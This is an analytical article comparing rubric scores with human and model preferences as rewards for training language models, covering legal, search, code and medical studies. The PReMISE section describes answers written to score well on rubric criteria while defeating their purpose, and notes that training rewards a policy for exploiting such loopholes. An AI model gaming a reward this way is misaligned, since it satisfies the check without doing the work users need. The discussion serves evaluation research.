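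The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of 100 tasks that Harvey compiled. In one, the lawyer revises an indemnification clause in the client's favour. In another, the lawyer charts the harms that a witness described in a deposition. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions listed six dimensions (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to the same level, which was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". It wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

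An attorney with more than 30 years of experience checked the levels and found the variation realistic. In a second check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Both checks relied on holistic judgment, so they favour levels that differ in ways holistic judgment can detect, which makes the intended order less neutral between the methods than it looks.

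Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and Snorkel AI recruited the rest. On one task, a lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, against Harvey's rubric. On the next task, the lawyer compared the three possible pairs of answers and could not call a tie. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

Each lawyer used both methods, but never on the same task. This stops the rubric from influencing a lawyer's preferences, but nobody can check whether a lawyer's rubric total contradicts that lawyer's own preference, as Pan and colleagues could with MultiPref. The study instead compares the methods across the whole group.

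| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favour the intended answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean Spearman correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 min | 4.74 min |

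The first row is the *win rate*, which counts a tie in rubric scores as half a win. Preferences lead by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

How much time comparing answers saves over scoring them depends on the number of answers. Three answers need three scores or three comparisons, and each answer appears in two comparisons, so the lawyer has already read much of the text by the second comparison. Comparing every pair among ten answers would take 45 comparisons, or about 86 minutes at the median speed, while scoring all ten would take about 47 minutes. A statistical model can rank ten answers from fewer pairs, but there is then less evidence for each answer's rank.

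### How a modest gap became a large one

The correlations make the rubrics look far worse than the win rates do, mainly because the researchers pooled many lawyers' judgments before calculating them. About 17 lawyers used each method on each task. For rubrics, the researchers averaged the scores at each level. For preferences, they fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each level $q$ a strength $\theta_q$ such that

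$$P(q \text{ beats } q') = \frac{e^{\theta_q}}{e^{\theta_q} + e^{\theta_{q'}}}$$

They then compared the order of the strengths, or of the average scores, with the intended order.

Pooling judgments cancels out individual mistakes. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each favours the intended answer 66.9% of the time, the majority favours it 93% of the time. If each favours it 54.2% of the time, the majority favours it only about 64% of the time. The 13-point gap between individuals becomes a 29-point gap between panels, not far from the gap in the table for whole tasks.

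The correlation stretches the gap again. With three levels and no ties, Spearman's rho for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and it works out as

$$\rho = 2s - 1$$

where $s$ is the share of pairs in the right order, with the excellent–intermediate pair counted twice. So 0.908 corresponds to about 95% of pairs and 0.150 to about 57.5%. Applying the same conversion to the win rates gives 0.34 and 0.08, a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.76.

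Russell Yang, who presented the study in a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026), explains that enough annotators would push the correlation towards 1 even if each was right only 51% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority vote would need nearly 7,000 independent judgments per pair to be right 95% of the time. The correlation therefore partly reflects the number of annotators.

The pooled result still matters to someone ranking a few models from thousands of judgments. As the number of lawyers grows, the average rubric scores settle on the order the rubric favours, and if that order is wrong, adding lawyers won't fix it. But a rubric reward usually comes from one judge reading each answer once, so the win rates are the better guide for rubric rewards.

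The panel calculation assumed that lawyers make mistakes independently, and the data fit this fairly well. When two lawyers judged the same pair of levels on the same task, they agreed on which level was better 55.3% of the time. Independent lawyers who each favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time. The lawyers generally leaned towards the higher level but otherwise seem to have shared few opinions about particular tasks, although they almost always saw different versions of the answers.

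The results by experience give less support to the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice preferred the higher-level answer 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with twenty years or more. The latter group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the most experienced lawyers were worse judges of legal writing or the "excellent" answers were not much better by their standards.

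*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) allows for another possibility, that experts can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. The benchmark ranks answers by the preferences of several attorneys, so each attorney could have a separate leaderboard.

### What happened when the weaker answers were longer

In the original pairs, the higher-level answer was longer 99.3% of the time, so someone could have recovered the intended order almost perfectly by always picking the longer answer. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

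The researchers tested this by reversing which answer was longer. They kept the excellent answer from each pair and had Claude write a new lower-level answer, longer than the excellent one by as many words as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, all based on pairs they had judged before. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

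To estimate how much of the original advantage came with length, *JudgmentBench* uses a simple model in which the reversal flips the effect of length, $L$, and leaves everything else, $Q$, unchanged:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L$ = 13.3 points and $Q$ = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. The interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

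Under the same model, the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the lengths were equal. This is close to the 54.2% for rubrics in the main study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The 300 pairs included no comparisons of good with intermediate answers, and the lawyers did not score the longer versions against the rubrics. Longer answers may also get higher rubric scores, since they have more chances to meet each criterion. Until someone repeats both methods with lengths matched, it is unclear how much of the 12.7-point lead would remain.

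A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a bias, because a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis. The model also assumes that rewriting an answer to be much longer changes only its length. If Claude added substance, some of the estimated effect of length is due to quality. The test understates the effect of length if Claude instead added padding, because the padding made the weaker answers worse.

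In the original study, lawyers favoured the higher level about as often when the lengths were close (64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps) as when they were far apart (65.7% in the quarter with the largest). If they were rewarding extra content, one might expect a larger difference in length to matter more, so this result points towards a rule of thumb.

### Why the rubrics barely separated the answers

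Harvey's rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria, with an average of 13. When the researchers compared the scores of answers at different levels on the same positive criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Compared with intermediate answers, excellent answers scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons, lower in 10.5% and the same in 75.4%.

On an average rubric, only about three lines would differ between two answers. Across the three pairs of levels, a line that differed favoured the higher-level answer about 55% of the time. Three such lines, if independent and equally weighted, would order a pair correctly about 57% of the time, close to the observed 54.2%. Some of the differences probably came from the lawyers, because the analysis also compares answers that different lawyers scored. On the 206 occasions when lawyers scored the same answer, they agreed moderately (coefficient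 0.442).

The rubrics may have been too coarse to capture real differences in quality, or the prompts may have mostly changed things the rubrics didn't cover. The same model wrote all three answers from the same source passages, so a rubric item that awards a point for mentioning a particular phrase from a transcript could easily give all three the same score.

To test the second reading, the researchers took five rubrics with 84 items and asked Harvey what each item was for. Sixty-seven items matched at least one of the six dimensions, most often completeness. An answer that handled ambiguity better or took a firmer position might have earned no credit for doing so. The lawyers who did the scoring had not written the rubrics. When a listener at the Snorkel AI talk asked whether better rubrics would have closed the gap, Yang said that a full answer would require comparing preferences with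 the best possible rubrics.

The poor result may therefore not extend to other rubrics. But the ties should worry anyone who trains on a rubric reward, because training also compares answers from one model to one prompt. If those answers all get the same score on most criteria, the few remaining criteria determine which answers the training reinforces.

### Model judges on the same legal work

The researchers also gave the completed tasks to eight language models, which scored them with the rubrics and also stated preferences, as the lawyers had. All eight recovered the intended order better with preferences than with rubrics. The table gives win rates for the lawyers and five of the models.

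| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A judge that always preferred the longer answer would score even higher than Claude Opus 4.8, and only human judges took part in the length reversal, so Claude's score does not show that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

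GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked the answers less accurately than chance, and its deductions explain much of this. From intermediate to good to excellent answers, the average positive points it gave rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions for errors and irrelevant material also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" answers came last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores raised their share only from 57% to 63%.

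GPT-5.4 may have penalized long answers too readily. Or the long answers may have contained more errors, in which case the deductions were right and the intended order is doubtful. Lawyers would have to check each deduction to find out.

Model judges did not reproduce the lawyers' order well with either method. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's order and the lawyers' was 0.200 for rubrics and 0.375 for preferences. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer, with 0.242 for rubrics and 0.611 for preferences. These correlations are again over three levels, and noise in the lawyers' own order lowers them, especially for rubrics.

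In the main study, each answer was excellent at everything or intermediate at everything, which is rare in real work. The researchers therefore generated answers with mixed settings, such as high precision and low nuance, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of answers with different average levels. It favoured the answer with the higher average 58% of the time when stating preferences and 45% when scoring with rubrics. For this judge, the gap between the two methods also appeared with mixed answers, but no lawyers compared those answers.

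### A Korean essay rubric with a steady total

A rubric can also separate two groups of texts clearly even when its total score is open to doubt. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyses scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44, and each reader gave every model a higher average than the students.

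Spelling and standard usage accounted for 4.72 points of the 18.35-point gap and suitable register for another 3.47, together 44.7%. The models' essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students' essays scored higher on creative content (4.44 against 1.39 out of 10), natural Korean phrasing (3.89 against 2.71 out of 5) and creative expression (1.39 against 0.64 out of 10).

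The weights reflect choices about what matters. Expression counts for half of the points here, but for only 10 of 45 in the national framework that the readers adapted. When Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally, the students' average was still below every model's, so the students' last place doesn't depend on giving expression half of the points.

The readers agreed much more on the total than on the qualities where students led. Park and Han measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers give identical scores and close to 0 when they don't distinguish the essays consistently. For the average of the three readers, it was 0.821 for the total, 0.405 for creative content and 0.231 for natural phrasing. A developer who saw only the 0.821 would have no reason to suspect that, on phrasing, one reader scored every model above the students and another scored the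 students above every model.

However, the study can't show that the rubric conflicts with the readers' holistic judgment, because they never chose favourites, compared pairs or gave any other overall judgment. The criterion scores may also be biased. The readers helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it, so they may have given lower creativity scores to essays they suspected a model had written. A study could supply the missing comparison by asking readers who know nothing about the sources which of two essays is better, before showing them any rubric.

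## Agreement with recorded human preferences

Experiments like *JudgmentBench* are small because every answer takes up experts' time. Reusing recorded preferences takes much less effort, and public collections hold many thousands of cases in which someone compared two answers to a prompt and picked one. Preference accuracy, the share of these pairs that the rubric ranks the same way the person did, is the most common evidence that a rubric tracks human judgment, but it also depends on choices unrelated to the rubric.

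### What moves the figure

Preference accuracy depends on how the researcher counts ties. In the earlier example of a judge with a 10% error rate and two answers one criterion apart, accuracy is 60% if a tie counts as a miss, 72% if it counts as half a match and 79% if the researcher drops tied pairs. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, a study of Tencent's Yuanbao search engine, drop tied pairs when they evaluate parts of their system. They divide the number of pairs in the right order by the number in the wrong order. For one model that grades documents from 0 to 3, this ratio was 4.82, so 82.8% of the pairs it didn't tie were in the right order.

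In BigCodeReward, a collection of human preferences between computer programs, people preferred the first program in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred the second in 43.4% and declared a tie in 11.6%. A coin flip between the two programs would match 44% of these verdicts, and a judge that never declared a tie could match at most 88.4%.

When a judge sees both answers at once, their order affects its verdicts. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, had an open-weight model compare the programs in BigCodeReward on one criterion at a time. The model favoured the first program in 44.4% of 75,177 verdicts and the second in 31.5%. They then swapped the programs, asked again and discarded the verdicts that changed, which were between a quarter and a third of them. The remaining verdicts split almost evenly, 40.3% to 42.0%. Preference accuracy rose by only one point, perhaps because a bias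 towards the first position also produces correct verdicts by chance when the preferred program comes first. A judge that scores each answer separately can't have this bias.

The choice of pairs can affect the agreement rate most. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,147 difficult pairs from existing collections. A pair could qualify if its prompt made several demands, some of them unstated, or if the rejected answer looked better on the surface because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. A pair could also qualify if a set of judge models found at least two reasoning errors, such as a step that the prompt does not support.

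Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred answer in 38.8% of these pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 40.2%, both below chance. These models are not worse than chance in general. Many of the pairs were included because the longer or more polished answer lost, and a judge biased toward length and polish will get those wrong. In *JudgmentBench*, where the intended winner was nearly always longer, the same bias would have produced an excellent score. Preference accuracy therefore depends on the judge, the rubric and the set of pairs, so comparing figures across sets makes little sense.

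### Criteria written by people and by models

Researchers can keep the judge and the set of pairs fixed and change only the rubric. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators write criteria for each prompt independently, without seeing any answers. A senior reviewer merged the two lists and kept only what both supported, usually four to six yes-or-no questions. They then ran each of seven judge models with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote for itself, and with the human-written rubric.

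| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human rubrics beat the model-written ones by 22 to 28 points. Models other than DeepSeek gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from their own rubrics. Using more compute to sample more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

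People did badly with the model-written rubrics too. On 100 of the pairs, two annotators picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics that Gemini wrote. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. This suggests that the rubric matters more here than who applies it. Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so it's unclear whether Gemini's rubrics made people less accurate.

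To explain the gap, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric line by line. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list, and the researchers call these hallucinated, which seems too harsh. Two of the methods produce about 15 criteria per prompt, so even if all 15 are sensible, about nine will probably have no match on a human list of six. The low recovery rates are more informative, but they are rough, because criteria had to be nearly equivalent to count as a match and the language model that did the matching agreed with people on only 79% of 200 criteria.

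For example, one user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that makes up a rate of 3% and penalises one that asks. Another user wanted code to convert every possible SQL query into a query for a different database. The human rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and say which queries it covers, while the model-written rubric checks for particular software libraries.

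In both cases the model wrote criteria for how to carry out the request but none for whether to do so. The same omission would explain the safety results, where the preferred answer is often a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% on those pairs with its own rubric and 91.3% with the human rubric.

Judges still made some errors when given the human rubrics. When two answers about hydration met every criterion, the judge used a consideration outside the rubric to separate them. In another case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge's response identified one answer as failing this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. A weighted sum would have reported a tie in the first case and deducted a fixed number of points in the second. The judges in this benchmark name a winner after reading the rubric, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence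 about a rubric reward.

### A case where model-written rubrics helped

The gap in *RubricBench* comes from pairs on which the obvious criteria tend to fail, and it is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. Model-written rubrics brought a large improvement in Yuanbao Search, a search engine that passes a small set of documents to a language model, which writes the answer. Lu and colleagues collected 2,000 human verdicts on which of two document sets was better. Annotators judged the sets on usefulness, timeliness, freshness and the need for authoritative sources, so their verdicts are less holistic than a plain statement of preference. The verdicts also concern documents rather than finished answers.

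Language models build the rubrics in several steps. Three models first answer the query using live web search, and a further step extracts criteria from their answers and merges them. Another pass reads the top 15 documents for the query and replaces broad headings with specific facts. For a query about a tablet, "performance" might become a particular speed increase. The final rubric has weighted criteria for what the documents should contain and deductions for what they should avoid.

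| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| All criteria weighted equally | 79.0% |
| One model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No specific criteria from the documents | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

With 2,000 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about two points either way, so the 0.3-point difference from the weights could easily be chance. Weights matter only when each document set does better than the other on some criteria. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, more than half of what the rubric added. Removing the specific criteria lowered it by 5.0 points, but those criteria also make the test easier than *RubricBench*. They come from the search engine's own top documents, so the rubric is fitted to the kind of material being compared, while the annotators for *RubricBench* had only the prompt.

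Of the remaining 21% of pairs, Lu and colleagues classify 7% as genuine misses, 10% as cases of partly satisfied criteria, and 4% as unclear queries where neither set was clearly better. The last group shouldn't be added back to the agreement rate, because a judge that has to choose between two equally good sets will match the human verdict about half the time by chance. The 79.3% therefore probably already includes roughly another 4% of pairs that matched by chance.

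### Scoring answers separately

In training, a rubric reward normally scores each answer separately. Li and colleagues tested whether this loses information, using 3,785 pairs from BigCodeReward that cover web pages, games, diagrams and scientific programs. Models wrote all the rubrics, and the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model that can read screenshots as well as code.

| Method | Preference accuracy |
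|---|---|
| Simple rubric, each program scored separately | 47.5–50.3% |
| Refined rubric, each program scored separately | 51.2–55.0% |
| No rubric | 60.4% |
| Refined rubric, programs compared on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

The refined rubrics come from a procedure that splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes any that are redundant or conflicting. The ranges reflect different ways of combining the verdicts: equal weights, weights chosen by a model, or a final judge that reads all the verdicts and picks a winner.

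Part of the increase from 47.5% to 61.8% came from a better rubric rather than from comparison. With refined rubrics, the best result for separate scoring is 55.0%, so comparison adds 6.8 points. But the 55.0% came from a weighted sum, while the 61.8% came from a final judge. When both methods use a final judge, separate scoring gets 51.2% or 53.3%, depending on the prompt wording, so comparison adds 10.6 or 8.5 points.

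Yes-or-no verdicts are a likely cause. If two web pages both have a working menu, both earn the point, even if someone comparing them would find one menu much easier to use. The lawyers' rubric scores in *JudgmentBench* also tied on most criteria. On WebDevJudge, a second set of preferences about web pages, the methods ranked in the same order: 61.1% for separate scoring, 65.0% for no rubric and 68.0% for Li and colleagues' criterion-by-criterion comparison.

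The rows for separate scoring are the relevant ones for rubric rewards, and in those rows the judge did better without a rubric. Better rubrics or a stronger judge might reverse this, since *RubricBench* shows how much human-written criteria can help. Training could also use comparisons, but they would need more verdicts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Scoring them separately takes 16 verdicts per criterion, while comparing every pair would take 120.

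Much of the full method's advantage over the rubric-free judge comes from written guidance rather than from criteria. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write guidance on where the judge and the human voters tended to disagree. Giving the judge this guidance without a rubric raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 64.4%. Adding criteria, comparisons and filtering raised it by another 1.9 points.

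One of the paper's examples also shows how a judge can make a good choice for poor reasons. The user wanted a program to draw Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rubric-free judge chose program A for its simplicity. The full method chose program B, mainly for its coloured output, its handling of the edges and its steady layout. But program A, as printed in the paper, gets three of the rule's eight cases wrong. Starting from a single live cell, it draws one diagonal line instead of Rule 30's intricate triangle. One criterion covered whether the rule was applied consistently, but the explanation of B's win on it concerns only the edges. Preference accuracy doesn't measure whether a judge chose B because of the fault in A or because of B's colours.

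### Preferences that nobody expressed

Some tests of this kind don't use human comparisons. To test whether rubrics help small judges, Gunjal and colleagues generated pairs of answers in which the rejected answer was a perturbed one. Judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's o3-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10. With a rubric, judges of every size more often rated the preferred answer higher, and the smallest models improved most. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer helped less.

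The researchers' method of making each pair determines its label, so a high score means that the judge can detect the sort of damage they introduced. Users choose between two honest attempts, which may require other abilities. The rubrics also came from reference answers, so they would favour the preferred answers by construction if those answers resembled the references. The judges gave one overall rating after reading the rubric, so the test provides little evidence about whether a weighted sum would have ranked the answers correctly.

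The best-known result in *Rubrics as Rewards* is a 28% relative gain in medicine, measured on a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench. A policy trained on a judge's ratings made without a rubric scored 0.249, while one trained on ratings made with a rubric in view scored 0.319. A policy trained on a weighted sum of scores from the same rubrics scored 0.298. HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics that physicians wrote, so the gain shows that training on model-written medical rubrics carries over to physician-written ones. It doesn't show that a doctor or patient would prefer the new answers, because an answer that mentions more things can score higher on both sets of rubrics even if it is harder to use.

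Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on science questions and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam scored without a rubric. The policies trained on ratings made with a rubric got 36.6% and 38.6% right, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, compared with 34.1% for training on ratings made without one. The two policies trained on weighted sums got 30.3% and 33.3%. Repeated runs varied by one to five points, so none of these differences is reliable, and the science results show no clear equivalent of the large gain in medicine.

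### Similar accuracy, different rubrics

Two rubrics can predict preferences equally well but differ in almost every other way. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits the structure, reliability, preference fit and robustness of rubrics that apply to many prompts rather than one. For structure, three models check each criterion on five points, such as whether it measures a single behaviour and has a clear scope. Reliability covers agreement between judges, one judge's consistency over repeated runs, and whether scores hold when the criterion is reworded. Preference fit includes preference accuracy and how many of the criteria apply to a typical prompt. For robustness, one model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and another decides which of the high-scoring answers actually defeat it.

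The table shows one result each for reliability, preference fit and robustness, averaged over four preference datasets. Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted like kappa but also works for graded scores.

| Rubric source | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Preference accuracy | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 52% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50% |
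| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 30% |
| PReMISE, as first mined | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46% |
| PReMISE, reselected for preferences | 0.50 | 68.6% | 43% |
| PReMISE, revised against exploits | 0.52 | 64.9% | 36% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that no raw source (the first six rows) is at once reliable, predictive of preferences and robust. Agreement between judges does not guarantee robustness: Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest exploit rate, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest of both. AgentEval comes closer to meeting all three criteria than the conclusion suggests, with the highest agreement, the second-lowest exploit rate and an accuracy within half a point of the best. But its alpha of 0.58 still indicates considerable disagreement, and a third of the exploits succeeded. The exploit rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed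 only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model flagged.

The sources differ little in preference accuracy, with the first five rows within 1.2 points of each other. AgentEval derives its criteria from task descriptions and uses no preference data, yet it predicts preferences about as well as rubrics derived from such data. Auto-Rubric's result is even more surprising, because in one of the four collections only 3% of its criteria, less than one out of twenty, applied to a typical prompt. If that is typical, the judge must have made most of its choices with no relevant criterion. The smallest judge in the study, Qwen3-32B, did better with no rubric than with the reselected PReMISE one. An accuracy of 68% therefore doesn't show how much a rubric helped unless it is compared with the same judge's accuracy without one.

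The last row matters most for training. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria to close loopholes, for example by capping the score of an answer that lacks something essential. Successful exploits fell by ten points, but preference accuracy did not change. Recorded answers probably contain few such exploits, because the models that wrote them were not trained on these rubrics. Training on a rubric rewards a policy for exploiting its loopholes, so the rubric's agreement with people can fall during training even if it was high on recorded pairs.

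### Rubrics learned from the preferences they predict

Several of these methods derive their criteria from preference data, which can make the test circular. The first version of the PReMISE rubric favours criteria on which paired answers often differ. Many pairs differ in length, for example, but the longer answer may be preferred in only half of them. Roy and colleagues therefore used the preference data again to select the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This raised preference accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

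The rubrics were mined from 1,000 pairs in each collection and tested on 3,000 others, so the gain doesn't come from memorising particular pairs. But pairs from one collection still share a style of prompt, a set of instructions to raters and often the raters themselves. In one of the four collections, UltraFeedback, the feedback comes from an AI model. A rubric mined there and applied by a model judge could score well without matching any person's opinion.

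Auto-Rubric (Xie et al., 2025) turns a small number of preference pairs into explicit criteria. Suppose the raters behind those pairs pick the longer answer 70% of the time, whatever it contains. A method that looks for what preferred answers have in common might produce the criterion "covers the subject thoroughly", and a judge might apply it by rewarding length. The rubric would then agree with the same raters on 70% of new pairs, but with raters who are indifferent to length on only 50%. The 70% agreement would look like successful validation on held-out data, even though the rubric had captured only the raters' tendency to pick longer answers.

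Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy in Roy and colleagues' audit, where its criteria and the test pairs came from the same collections. Zhang and colleagues tested it on *RubricBench* with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and it reached 56.8% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the same judge without a rubric. The shared collections may have inflated Auto-Rubric's accuracy in the audit, but these results don't prove it, because the *RubricBench* pairs are harder and the two studies used different judges.

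The remedy is to hold out prompts and raters as well as pairs. A researcher would learn the rubric from one group's preferences on one set of prompts, then test it on all four combinations of old and new prompts with old and new raters. If accuracy falls only on new prompts, the criteria are too closely tied to particular tasks, and if it falls only with new raters, they are too closely tied to the first group's tastes. All the pairs for a prompt have to stay on the same side of the split, which a random division of pairs does not ensure.

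Li and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by applying guidance learned from BigCodeReward to WebDevJudge. The guidance improved the rubric-free judge by 2.7 points on WebDevJudge, compared with 2.9 to 4.0 points on BigCodeReward. For the criterion-by-criterion method, the improvement fell from about three points to 0.7. Some of the guidance was therefore specific to BigCodeReward, even though both datasets concern code.

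Circularity can also arise when the rubric shapes the human labels. In a separate test of document retrieval in Yuanbao Search, Lu and colleagues had annotators use the rubric as a guide when marking documents as relevant. Agreement with such labels shows that a model and a person apply the instructions in the same way, but it can't show that the instructions leave something out. For *RubricBench*, annotators wrote the criteria without seeing any answers, and the preferences came from older collections, so neither could easily influence the other.

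## Agreement among people on single criteria

A rubric reward has a clear target only if people can agree on whether an answer meets each criterion. In the largest test so far, physicians judging the same answer against the same criterion disagreed more than a fifth of the time. Agreeing on a single criterion should be easier than agreeing on overall quality, because "Does the answer tell the parent to call an ambulance?" leaves less room for taste than "Is this a good answer?"

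### Physicians re-grading HealthBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across many. These cover behaviours the developers thought especially important, such as referring emergencies or asking for missing details, and physicians validated them by consensus. *RubricsTree* (2026), which trains a model on this part of HealthBench, describes the criteria as unambiguous and agreed upon across raters. But the consensus was about what a good answer should do, so physicians can still disagree about whether a particular answer does it.

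Arora and colleagues tested this by having 186 of the physicians mark whether answers met the consensus criteria. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The main measure was macro-F1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI-written health summaries that reused HealthBench's judge, computes macro-F1 by comparing the judge with each physician's verdict separately, not with a majority vote. When two physicians disagree, the judge therefore always disagrees with one of them.

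GPT-4.1, the judge that HealthBench uses, scored 0.709. The audit repeated the test on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1 thus agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard.

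Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases and that 77.0% of all verdicts were "met". If every case had exactly two graders, as 94.1% do, both would say "met" on about 66 cases in 100, both would say "unmet" on about 12, and they would split on the other 22 or 23. Raw agreement would then be 77.5%. A grader who marked everything "met" without reading it would match a physician 77.0% of the time.

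Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows how little this is. Two graders who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

At the same rate of disagreement, kappa would be 0.55 if half the verdicts were "met" and 0.12 if 85% were. The same counts give a macro-F1 of 0.68 between two physicians, the average of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "unmet". When one physician says an answer fails a criterion, a second physician agrees about half the time. This matters for training because a criterion that nearly every answer meets can separate answers only through its "unmet" verdicts.

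Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement, which caps what any judge could score, but the cap is higher than 0.709. A judge that matched every unanimous pair and called every split case "unmet" would score 0.86, though no judge could know in advance which cases will split. Even in the simple model used earlier, where each rater matches a consensus equally often, a perfect judge would score about 0.78.

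### Where the variance lies

To find out where the differences between verdicts come from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model in which each verdict $y$ (1 for "met", 0 for "unmet") is a sum of four parts:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate of "met", $a$ is how far a physician's own rate lies above or below that average, $b$ is how far a criterion's rate does, and $e$ is the remainder. The model estimates how much $a$, $b$ and $e$ vary.

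| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Taking square roots turns these into percentage points. A typical physician's rate of "met" is about 7 points from the average, and a typical criterion's is about 17 points from it. Harsh and lenient graders are therefore a small part of the problem. Dropping the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual rates lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 points. The 15.8% for the criterion reflects differences in how often answers meet each criterion, not how much physicians disagree about it.

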